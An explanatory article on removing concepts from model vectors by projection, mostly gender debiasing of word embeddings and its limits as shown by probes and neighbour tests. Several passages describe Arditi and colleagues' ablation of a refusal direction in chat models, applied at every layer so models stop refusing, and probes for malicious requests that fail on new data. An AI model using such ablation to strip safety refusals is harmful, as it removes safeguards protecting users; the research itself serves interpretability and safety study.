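# Removing a concept by projection: from debiased word embeddings to ablated refusal directions

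## Word vectors, directions and removal by projection

Concept erasure is the editing of a language system's internal vectors so that a chosen concept, such as gender, no longer shows in them. A vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents a word or a piece of text. In the simplest technique, projection, researchers find a direction in the vector space that seems to represent the concept, then subtract the part of each vector that lies along it. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied projection to gender in word vectors. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied it to chat models, using a direction associated with refusing requests. The subtraction is simple, but its effect is harder to determine because a concept can leave traces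 in a vector outside the chosen direction.

### How a word gets its vector

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur together. It relies on the distributional hypothesis, usually credited to the linguist Zellig Harris, that words appearing in similar contexts have similar meanings. The best-known software for building such tables is word2vec, developed at Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described its two training schemes, one that predicts a word from its neighbours and another, skip-gram, that predicts the neighbours from the word.

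Skip-gram reads through a text of $T$ words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set it the goal of making an average log probability as large as possible. In compact notation the average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(w,c)}\log p(c\mid w)$$

The sum runs over every pair of a word $w$ in the text and a neighbour $c$ within a set number of places on either side. Every word has two vectors, one for use as the centre word and one for use as context. The probability $p$ rises with the dot product of $w$'s centre vector and $c$'s context vector. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Computing $p$ exactly is far too slow because each prediction requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, so in practice the model is trained to distinguish each real pair of neighbours from $k$ pairs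 drawn at random. Training raises the dot product for pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for the random ones.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends up. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the optimum is

$$w\cdot c=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k,\qquad \mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

where PMI, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose "nurse" accounts for one in 10,000 of the words in a corpus's word-context pairs, "hospital" for one in 1,000 of the contexts, and the two meet in one pair per million. Chance would give one in ten million. The ratio is 10, the PMI is about 2.3, and with $k=5$ training pulls the dot product towards $2.3-1.6=0.7$. Real embeddings have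 far fewer dimensions than words (300 against 3 million in the Google News table that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied), so the fit is a compromise, and frequent pairs weigh most in it.

A word's vector reflects all the contexts in which the word appears, and it can pick up gender from them indirectly. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention the case they find unusual. By a simple count of these pairs, "nurse" would be a male word. In the embedding it lies closer to "female" than to "male", because many of the contexts in which "nurse" appears also suit words for women.

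### Similarity, and differences that stand for relations

The usual measure of similarity between two word vectors is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which runs from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for vectors that point the same way. Many researchers first rescale every word vector to length 1, and then the cosine and the dot product coincide.

The running example uses four invented vectors with three dimensions instead of the 300 in the Google News embedding. They represent occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues found at the extreme "she" and "he" ends of that embedding.

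| Word | he–she axis (female positive) | stereotype axis | unrelated axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| receptionist | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| captain | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| boss | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

The vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have lengths of about 0.95 and 0.9, so their dot product, $0.20+0.64-0.01=0.83$, differs from their cosine, which is about 0.97. The cosine between "nurse" and "captain" is about −0.98.

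Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that each relation between words has a characteristic offset, or difference between the words' vectors. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is very close to the vector for "queen". Similarly, "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is nearest to "Paris".

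Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a simple explanation. They describe each word by yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not, and assume that each attribute multiplies the word's chance of occurring with any given context by its own factor, independently of the other attributes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so switching "masculine" to "feminine" changes the log co-occurrence with a given context by the same amount whether the word started as "king" or as "man". Vectors built from those logarithms therefore shift by the same offset. The analogy is exact in the model and approximate in real text, where it persists even when the corpus no longer contains the pairs themselves ("king" with "queen", "man" with "woman"), so the information must come from the rest of the vocabulary.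 Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, had earlier proved a related result for skip-gram under the idealised assumption that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly.

The famous analogy examples make the geometry look somewhat cleaner than it is. Standard analogy code excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed that rule and found that the nearest word to the computed point was the starting word in 93% of cases, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" mostly gives "king". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, made the same change on a standard test set and saw accuracy drop from 0.74 to 0.21. The analogy "he is to doctor as she is to" returns "nurse" with the rule and "doctor"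 without it. The offset is therefore usually small next to the distance between words, but it does seem to be real. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) used measures that avoid the problem and still found consistent offsets between correctly paired words in several standard embeddings, though it attributed part of the earlier success to something other than correct pairing. It seems fair to treat gender as a rough tendency shared by many word pairs, and a single "gender direction" as an estimate of that tendency.

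### Directions, subspaces and projection

A direction is a unit vector $v$, taken to stand for a concept. The simplest gender direction is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he", rescaled to length 1. The dot product $x\cdot v$ gives the amount of $x$ that lies along $v$, with a sign that tells which way it points. Projection subtracts that amount:

$$x' = x-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

The vector $x'$ has no component along $v$, because $x'\cdot v = x\cdot v-(x\cdot v)(v\cdot v)$ and $v\cdot v=1$ for a unit vector. The projection leaves the part of $x$ orthogonal to $v$ unchanged, and applying it again has no further effect. It is also the smallest change to $x$ that brings its component along $v$ to zero.

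Sometimes one direction seems too few to capture a concept, and one can remove a subspace instead. A subspace is the set of all vectors built by scaling and adding a few directions $b_1,\dots,b_k$, chosen to be perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Projecting out the subspace means subtracting the component along each direction, $x'=x-\sum_j (x\cdot b_j)\,b_j$. With $k=1$ this is the formula above.

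For the toy words, take the he–she axis as the direction, $v=(1,0,0)$. The component of "nurse" along it is 0.5, so

$$\text{nurse}'=(0.5,\,0.8,\,0.1)-0.5\,(1,0,0)=(0,\,0.8,\,0.1)$$

The first coordinate is now zero. Its original value may still be predictable from the remaining coordinates, depending on how the coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. The formula does not take this into account.

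### Probes

Researchers usually test whether vectors carry information about a property by training a probe, a classifier that learns to predict the property from a model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If the probe succeeds on examples it did not see in training, the vectors carry that information. Researchers also use probes to measure recoverability, which is the degree to which a concept can still be read from vectors after an attempt to remove it.

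A linear probe computes a score $a\cdot x+b$, with learned weights $a$ and a learned constant $b$, and assigns the class by the score's sign. This divides the space with one flat surface. With weights $(1,0,0)$ and no constant, the probe gives the unedited toy words scores of 0.5, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.4, and classifies all four correctly by gender.

A nonlinear probe can sometimes read a concept that no linear probe can. Suppose a concept is present at the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and absent at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. No straight line separates the two pairs. Both classes also have the same average, $(0,0)$, so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction to project out. A small neural network with a layer of two nonlinear units before the final score can still detect the concept by computing $|x_1+x_2|$, which equals 2 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. A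 support vector machine with a kernel is another nonlinear probe. It keeps some of the labelled training examples and scores a new vector by its similarity to each, often $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}$, which decreases with distance, so its boundary can curve around clusters. Linear guardedness guarantees only that no linear predictor beats a constant guess, so it doesn't rule out nonlinear probes like these.

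A probe's failure shows only that this probe, with this much data, could not read the concept from the vectors. Success can also mislead, because a large enough probe may "learn the task" itself (*On the data requirements of probing*, 2022), and its accuracy then reflects its own capacity as well as how easily the concept can be read from the vectors. A probe may also work only on the kind of data it was trained on. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests from the activations of Gemma-3-4b-it, a small chat model from Google. One scored 99.6% on data like its training set but 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. It had probably learned something about the dataset that correlated with harm, so the first score alone would have been misleading.

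### From a fixed table to a running model

A word embedding stores one vector for "read" whether the verb is in the present or the past tense, and "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current chat models, computes its vectors afresh for each text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, the stream for token $i$ starts as an entry from an embedding table, and each layer $l$ then adds to it twice:

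$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}=x_i^{(l)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big),\qquad x_i^{(l+1)}=\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}+\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step brings in information from the tokens up to and including $i$. The MLP, a small network, works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token. An activation, a vector taken from the middle of this process, can therefore reflect the whole text so far, including properties that no single word has, such as whether a request is harmful.

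Projection has to be applied only once to a table of word vectors, but in a transformer a later layer can recompute the deleted component from what remains and add it back. Arditi and colleagues therefore apply the subtraction after every addition to the residual stream, in every layer and at every token. A transformer's vectors also have a definite use as input to the rest of the model, which may use different information from what a probe can detect.

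### Three claims that need separate evidence

After a projection, a researcher might claim that the concept cannot be read from the vectors. This is a claim about the information in the vectors. Probes test it, but the result holds only for the family of probes and the data used.

The claim that the model does not use this direction is a different one. Projection at every step guarantees this because any later computation that reads the component along $v$ gets zero. But the model may also represent the concept along other directions and continue to use those. A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. For example, a probe might read a sentence's length from the model's activations even though the model's output does not depend on it.

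The third claim is that the behaviour has gone, and only the model's output can support it. Even then, the result depends on how the output is scored. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because a garbled answer would pass as compliance, they also use a separate model to judge whether the answer is harmful.

Any of these can be true without the others. A chat model could stop refusing even though a probe can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in its activations. A model could also keep a behaviour after losing a direction that contributed to it, if another direction carries enough of the same signal.

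For a word embedding, only the claim about readable information applies to the table itself, because a table has no later layers and gives no answers. The other two apply only to a program that uses the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that uses an embedding to look for a computer science student at Carnegie Mellon University. It finds two web pages that differ only in the names John and Mary, and it ranks John's page higher because the embedding places computing terms nearer to male names. If editing the embedding made the two pages tie, that would show that the ranking had changed, but a probe might still recover gender from the edited vectors.

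## Removing the gender direction from word2vec (2016)

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove gender from some words in the Google News embedding and keep it in others. "Queen" and "sister" are female by definition and should stay that way, whereas "nurse" and "programmer" should not lean towards either gender. Projecting every vector would remove gender from all four words, so their method needs both a direction that represents gender and a list of the words that should have no component along it.

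### Estimating the direction

The vector for "she" minus the vector for "he" would do as a first estimate, but any single pair brings its own quirks. "Man", for instance, is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues pooled ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two vectors in pair $i$, the gender direction $g$ is the top principal component of these differences, the unit vector along which they extend furthest overall:

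$$g=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{10}(d_i\cdot v)^2$$

For the gender pairs, the first component explained most of the variance. For ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, the variance explained falls off gradually from one component to the next. The researchers therefore kept one direction, although their algorithm also allows for several.

They then checked the pairs against human judgment. Crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, supplied words that are male or female by definition (such as "menswear") and words that carry a gender stereotype (such as "sewing"). The researchers took the 100 most frequent suggestions of each kind and guessed each word's gender by whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he". The guess was right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. This is good evidence that the difference between the vectors for "she" and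 "he" captures what people mean by gender. But the direction alone isn't enough to separate definition from stereotype, because it picks up "waitress" and "nurse" in much the same way, although only "waitress" is female by definition.

### Deciding which words should be neutral

To separate gender-specific words from neutral ones, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the dictionary definitions of 26,377 common words for terms such as "female" and "brother", then went through the results by hand and kept 218 gender-specific words. They called doubtful cases neutral, including clothing, because people of any gender can wear a vest. They then trained a linear classifier on this list and ran it over the rest of the 3 million entries, which brought the number of gender-specific words to 6,449. Everything else counted as neutral.

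The extended list probably contains a fair number of mistakes. In cross-validation, the classifier reached an F-score of 0.63, where 1 would mean it found every gender-specific word and no others. Any stereotyped word that it wrongly labels gender-specific keeps its gender component.

### Neutralize and equalize

The main version of the method, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first, neutralize, projects $g$ out of each neutral word's vector and rescales the result to length 1. In the toy example, projection turned "nurse" into $(0,\,0.8,\,0.1)$, and rescaling turns that into about $(0,\,0.99,\,0.12)$.

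After neutralizing, "nurse" can still be closer to one word of a gendered pair than to the other, because the two words may also differ in ways unrelated to $g$. Suppose "grandmother" is $(0.28,\,0.96,\,0)$ and "grandfather" is $(-0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$, two more invented vectors, each of length 1. The neutralized "nurse" has a dot product of 0.95 with "grandmother" and 0.79 with "grandfather". Its gender component is zero, so the whole difference comes from the second axis.

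The second step, equalize, removes such differences. It takes the average of the two vectors, deletes the component along $g$ and calls the result $\nu$. With a single gender direction, the new vectors are

$$\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu-\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

The more female word of the pair takes the plus sign. The square root makes both vectors length 1. Here $\nu=(0,\,0.88,\,0)$, so the pair becomes $(0.47,\,0.88,\,0)$ and $(-0.47,\,0.88,\,0)$, and "nurse" now has a dot product of 0.87 with each. After both steps, every neutral word is equally close to both words in an equalized pair.

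The algorithm centres each pair along $g$ before it assigns the signs. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both fall on the female side in the Google News embedding, perhaps because of phrases such as "male nurse". If the algorithm only rescaled the two components without centring them, both words would end up with the same vector.

Equalizing also removes some legitimate distinctions. One can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it, and a language model that uses the equalized vectors loses that difference. The researchers therefore offered a soft variant, which applies one linear transformation to the whole embedding. They chose the transformation to change the dot products between words as little as possible while shrinking the neutral words' components along $g$. A parameter $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls how much weight the shrinking gets, and for large $\lambda$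 the variant amounts to the full projection. In their tests, the soft variant removed fewer stereotypes than hard debiasing did.

### Direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished two ways in which gender can show in an embedding. Direct bias is an association between a neutral word and explicitly gendered words, as when "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". They measured it over a set $N$ of neutral words:

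$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. At $c=0$ any overlap with $g$ counts in full, and at $c=1$ each word counts in proportion to its overlap. With $c=1$, 327 occupation words scored 0.08, which the researchers took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. Randomly oriented 300-dimensional vectors would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only modestly toward one gender. Still, occupations' positions on the she–he axis had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were.

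Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that arises from gender. The researchers' example is the line from "football" to "softball". Among the occupations closest to the "softball" end were "pitcher", which belongs there, and "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress", which have no obvious link to the sport. To estimate how much of such a similarity comes from gender, they split each unit vector into its component along $g$ and the remainder, $w=w_g+w_\perp$, and defined

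$$\beta(w,v)=\left(w\cdot v-\frac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}\right)\Big/\;w\cdot v$$

This is the fraction of the similarity that disappears when one removes $g$ from both word vectors and rescales them. The similarity of "softball" to "receptionist" fell by 67%, to "waitress" by 35%, and to "pitcher" by −1%, meaning it rose slightly. The similarity between "football" and "businessman" fell by 31%.

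The percentage depends heavily on the words' original similarity. If two words each have a gender component of 0.3, the shared component adds 0.09 to their dot product. $\beta$ is then 66% if the dot product is 0.13, but only 7% if it is 0.6.

A more serious limitation is that $\beta$ counts only the component along $g$ as gender. In the toy example, "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.972 before the projection and 0.969 after it, so $\beta$ is about 0.3%, even though the axis that makes them similar is the one labelled "stereotype". Once both words have been neutralized, $\beta$ is zero by definition. It can therefore be informative about the original embedding, but it cannot detect indirect bias that remains after neutralization.

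### What the evaluation could detect

For the main evaluation, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the embedding for pairs of words $x$ and $y$ such that "she is to $x$ as he is to $y$". They scored each pair by the cosine between "she" minus "he" and $x$ minus $y$, and considered only pairs whose vectors were at most 60 degrees apart. Ten crowd workers then judged whether each of the 150 best pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a stereotype. In the original embedding, a majority of workers called 29 of the 150 pairs (19%) stereotyped, including "sewing" with "carpentry" and "nurse" with "surgeon". After hard debiasing, the share was 6%. The number of pairs that workers found appropriate, such as "ovarian cancer" with "prostate cancer", stayed about the same.

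The method almost guarantees this drop. After equalizing, "she" minus "he" lies entirely along $g$. After neutralizing, the difference between any two neutral words has no component along $g$, so their score is exactly zero and a pair such as "nurse" and "surgeon" cannot make the list. In the published list of analogies, each of the nine pairs that a majority still called stereotyped contains a word from the gender-specific list, as in "hostess" with "bartender" and "maid" with "housekeeper". The test shows that the projection worked as designed along $g$, but it gives little evidence about whether "nurse" is still close to "receptionist".

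Debiasing also changed the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician". Since the usual rule excludes "doctor" as an answer, "physician" may simply be the nearest word left. Because of problems like this, Nissim and colleagues concluded that analogies are probably not the right tool for detecting bias in embeddings.

The evidence that debiasing did no damage is stronger. Scores on two benchmarks that compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0. Changes this small are expected after deleting one of 300 dimensions.

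Bolukbasi and colleagues had no comparable test for indirect bias. They said their success was hard to quantify because they had no ground truth, an independent standard of how similar "receptionist" and "softball" would be if gender played no part, so they offered the softball example instead. After hard debiasing, the occupations nearest the "softball" end were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". "Receptionist" and "waitress" had moved down the list, but "bookkeeper", one of the original examples of indirect bias, had only slipped from second place to fourth. The researchers called the improvements promising and qualitative, which seems fair for a single example.

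### Simpler projections

Schmidt (2015) had proposed much the same operation a few months earlier in a blog post, *Rejecting the gender binary*, which Bolukbasi and colleagues credited as independent work. He trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors. He then subtracted from every word vector its component along "he" minus "she", then its component along "man" minus "woman". He wanted to explore how words would relate if patterns of gender did not exist, so he had no reason to exempt words like "queen" or "sister".

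Before the projection, the words nearest to "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards, "he" was the closest, "guy" had risen from 1,826th to about sixth, and "professor" had replaced "teacher" in the list. For "bossy", the projection brought "arrogant" and "cocky" fairly close. The two directions are not perpendicular, so the second subtraction puts back a small component along the first. Building a subspace from perpendicular directions avoids this.

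Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, also projected every word, using a single direction from "himself" and "herself". They used GloVe, a word embedding that fits dot products to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. Before the projection, the gender associations of 62 occupations correlated at 0.57 with the proportions of men and women who held those jobs in the United Kingdom. Afterwards the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. In the original embedding, male names were also closer to words about work and female names to words about family, but the projection closed only 37.5% of that gap for a standard list of names (66% for a longer list).

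Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, argued that projecting the gender direction out of every word works better than hard debiasing and needs no word lists or equalizing. They computed the direction either from gendered word pairs or from names, by subtracting the average vector of ten common male names from that of ten female names. The two directions had a dot product of 0.81. Much of their evidence for the simpler method comes from a coherence test, which ranks professions by similarity to the average male word and again by similarity to the average female word, then correlates the two rankings. The correlation was 0.798 in the original embedding, 0.917 after hard debiasing and 0.996 after projection.

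That last number largely follows from using the same word pairs for the test and the direction, since removing the direction makes the two averages nearly identical. Projection had no advantage over hard debiasing on a different test, which measures whether male terms are closer to career words and female terms to family words. The score, where zero means no association, fell from 1.623 to 1.221 with hard debiasing and to 1.233 with projection. Because the score is divided by the spread of the associations, it doesn't show what fraction of the bias remains, but it was well above zero with either method.

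Dev and Phillips also found that hard debiasing damaged the embedding more than simple projection did. On one similarity benchmark, hard debiasing lowered the score from 0.637 to 0.537, while simple projection lowered it to 0.627. Others who tried hard debiasing on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia saw a loss of less than one point on a 100-point scale, so the larger loss may be partly due to the implementation.

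### Keeping gender in one coordinate

The evidence for that smaller loss comes from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Zhao and colleagues objected that hard debiasing relies on a classifier to pick the neutral words, so the classifier's errors carry over. They also wanted to keep gender information for fields such as medicine, where it can matter. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, separates gender from the rest of the vector during training.

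Each vector has a reserved coordinate $w^{(g)}$ for gender and a remainder $w^{(a)}$ for everything else. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

$$J=J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

$J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe objective. $J_D$ pushes words that are male by definition away from words that are female by definition, but only in the reserved last coordinate. $J_E$ is the sum of $(v_g\cdot w^{(a)})^2$ over the neutral words, where $v_g$ is the average difference between male and female words in the remaining coordinates, re-estimated at the start of each pass through the data. $J_E$ therefore penalizes any component of a neutral word along $v_g$. Someone who wants vectors without gender can then drop the last coordinate.

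By the usual measure, GN-GloVe removed less of the gender component than hard debiasing did. The average size of occupation words' projections on the he–she direction was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for hard-debiased GloVe. But GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitional gender from stereotype. In a test of which of four word pairs matched "he" and "she", it chose the definitional pair (such as "waiter" and "waitress") 97.7% of the time, against 84.1% for hard debiasing. On 40 questions whose definitional pairs were not used as seeds in training, GN-GloVe scored 75% and hard debiasing 25%.

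Zhao and colleagues also tested the embeddings in a coreference system, a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In one set of sentences, the correct answer fits a gender stereotype, as in "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", where "he" refers to the CEO. A second set swaps the pronouns so that the correct answer goes against the stereotype. The table gives the system's accuracy as F1 scores out of 100.

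| Embedding | Ordinary text | Fits stereotype | Against stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 66.5 | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 66.2 | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 66.2 | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 65.9 | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

This is the best evidence from these years that removing a gender direction changes what a program does. Both methods cut the gap by about half with almost no loss in performance on ordinary text, but the remaining 16 points are still a large gap. The coreference system may have learned some of it from its own training text, and some may come from gender information left in the vectors. The experiment cannot separate these two sources. Its results make the claim in Bolukbasi and colleagues' abstract that applications could use their embeddings "without amplifying gender bias" look premature.

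### The definition these methods share

The methods differ in which words they change, how they estimate the direction and whether they act during training or afterwards. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, pointed out that hard debiasing and GN-GloVe nonetheless rely on the same definition of bias, a word's projection on the gender direction:

$$\mathrm{bias}(w)=w\cdot(\text{he}-\text{she})$$

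Schmidt's post and the simpler projections remove the same quantity, with small variations in the choice of word pairs. The definition makes this quantity easy to compute, agrees reasonably well with people's judgments of stereotypes, and specifies exactly what to subtract.

The definition also defines bias for one word at a time, relative to a few explicitly gendered words. A neutral word that is equally close to "he" and "she" has no bias, whatever its other neighbours are. The definition therefore excludes indirect bias, which concerns similarities between neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg noted that Bolukbasi and colleagues had named indirect bias in the extended version of their paper, but had not measured its extent before and after debiasing or offered a method to deal with it.

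## Gender recovered from neighbouring words (2019)

Gonen and Goldberg argued that indirect bias is the larger part of the problem. Projection changes how close a neutral word is to "he" and "she", but it hardly changes how close neutral words are to one another. If $g$ is the gender direction, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the vectors $x$ and $y$ after projection, then

$$x'\cdot y'=x\cdot y-(x\cdot g)(y\cdot g)$$

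Removing the gender direction from two word vectors reduces their dot product only by the product of their gender components, which is usually small. The occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured had an average component of 0.08, and for two words with components of that size the reduction is 0.0064.

In the toy example the gender components are much larger, but most of the similarity survives. The dot product of "nurse" and "receptionist" goes from 0.83 to 0.63, and that of "nurse" and "captain" from −0.88 to −0.63. After hard debiasing rescales the vectors to length 1, the values are about 0.97 and −0.97. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and nearly opposite "captain". Anyone who knows that "receptionist" used to lean female can therefore guess that "nurse" did too.

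### Recovering the original leaning

Gonen and Goldberg tested this on hard-debiased word2vec and on GN-GloVe. They defined a word's original bias as its projection on "he" minus "she" before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, they used ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same corpus to calculate this. They kept only common lower-case words and dropped each method's list of gendered words, such as "mother" and "queen", which left 26,189 words for word2vec and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

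The clustering test used k-means to split 1,000 words, the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning, into two groups. K-means places two centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. It uses no gender labels, so a split unrelated to gender would match the original leanings about half the time. In the hard-debiased embedding, the split matched them for 92.5% of the words.

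They also proposed a measure called bias by neighbours, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that leaned male or female before debiasing. "Nurse" scores as female if its neighbours are words such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They found each word's neighbours in the debiased embedding and correlated the male share with the word's original bias. A correlation near zero would mean that a word's neighbours no longer indicate its original bias.

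Their last probe was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can draw a curved boundary. They trained it on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words, half from each gender, and tested it on the other 4,000.

| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, match with original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of original bias with bias by neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
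| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine, accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Debiasing removed some of the gender information. The classifier's error rate on word2vec rose from under 2% to 11%, and the correlation for professions fell noticeably. But far more remained than one would expect from an embedding in which these words have no bias by the 2016 definition.

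The GN-GloVe results don't depend on the coordinate that the embedding reserves for gender. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, repeated the tests without that coordinate, and a linear probe still recovered words' original gender leaning with 99.1% accuracy. Its accuracy on hard-debiased GloVe vectors was 92.5%.

Gonen and Goldberg also ran three versions of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words are to two other sets and checks how often a random regrouping of the words would give an equally strong association. They used names such as Amy and John instead of words like "girl" and "brother", because the debiasing methods handle explicitly gendered words well. Male and female names still differed in their association with career and family words, with mathematics and the arts, and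 with science and the arts. In that order, the p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 for hard-debiased word2vec, and $7.7\times10^{-5}$, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe.

These are the weakest of the results, because a p-value is a poor measure of the size of an association and there are no "before" figures for comparison. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) also shows mathematically that WEAT has a flaw. A word vector's length depends on how frequent the word is, and the cosine divides by that length, so a perfectly neutral word can seem to favour one set over the other just because the words in the two sets differ in frequency. The eight male names and eight female names are not guaranteed to match in frequency.

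### Why the direction is only an indicator

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. Someone who deletes the height column from a table of people's heights and shoe sizes can still estimate each person's height fairly well, because tall people tend to have large feet. Similarly, projection removes the coordinate along "he" minus "she" but leaves unchanged the many other coordinates that correlate with it.

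Ethayarajh and colleagues provide some evidence for how this correlation arises. They compared each word's gender association in a skip-gram embedding with the value it would have if the vectors reproduced the co-occurrence statistics exactly. For "nurse", the association was −0.190 in the corpus and −1.047 in the embedding (negative means female). Across 68 stereotyped words, the average size of the association rose from 0.253 in the corpus to 0.450 in the embedding, while for 200 randomly chosen neutral words it barely changed (0.125 and 0.119). They attribute the increase to the contexts that words share. If that is right, deleting the female component of "nurse" leaves the influence of those shared contexts in the rest of the vector.

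### Topic or gender?

An embedding can have a high bias by neighbours without containing anything objectionable. "Chemist" probably has other scientific words as neighbours, and many of those leaned male in the original embedding. It would keep these neighbours even after a perfect removal of gender, because they share a topic. The measure would still count them as male, since it labels each neighbour by its leaning before debiasing. Lowering the score would require moving "chemist" away from words on its own topic.

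The same problem affects clustering. The most male-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's word2vec list include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", with "teammates" and "knee surgery" further down. The female list includes "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums". K-means may have partly separated sport from clothing and motherhood. The support vector machine has the same weakness because its training and test words come from the same topics. A better test would train on some topics and test on others.

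Topic does not seem to explain everything, though. Dawkins took 32 adjectives stereotypically applied to women, such as "lovely" and "hysterical", and measured how much more strongly they were associated with female-stereotyped occupations than with male-stereotyped ones. "Hysterical" and "librarian" have no obvious topic in common, so gender is the likelier link. Hard debiasing reduced the adjectives' association with explicitly female words from 0.069 to zero, but their association with female-stereotyped occupations fell only from 0.064 to 0.047. In GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate, the association with occupations did not fall at all (0.066).

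Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, tried to separate closeness due to gender from closeness due to topic. In GloVe, "housekeeper" is the 9th nearest neighbour of "receptionist" and "hairdresser" the 15th, which they attribute mostly to gender. They call such closeness illicit. They use Bolukbasi and colleagues' $\beta$ to compute the fraction of two words' similarity that comes from gender, and score a word by the share of its neighbours for which this fraction exceeds a threshold. The measure therefore avoids penalising "chemist" for its topic but, like $\beta$, misses gender information outside the gender direction.

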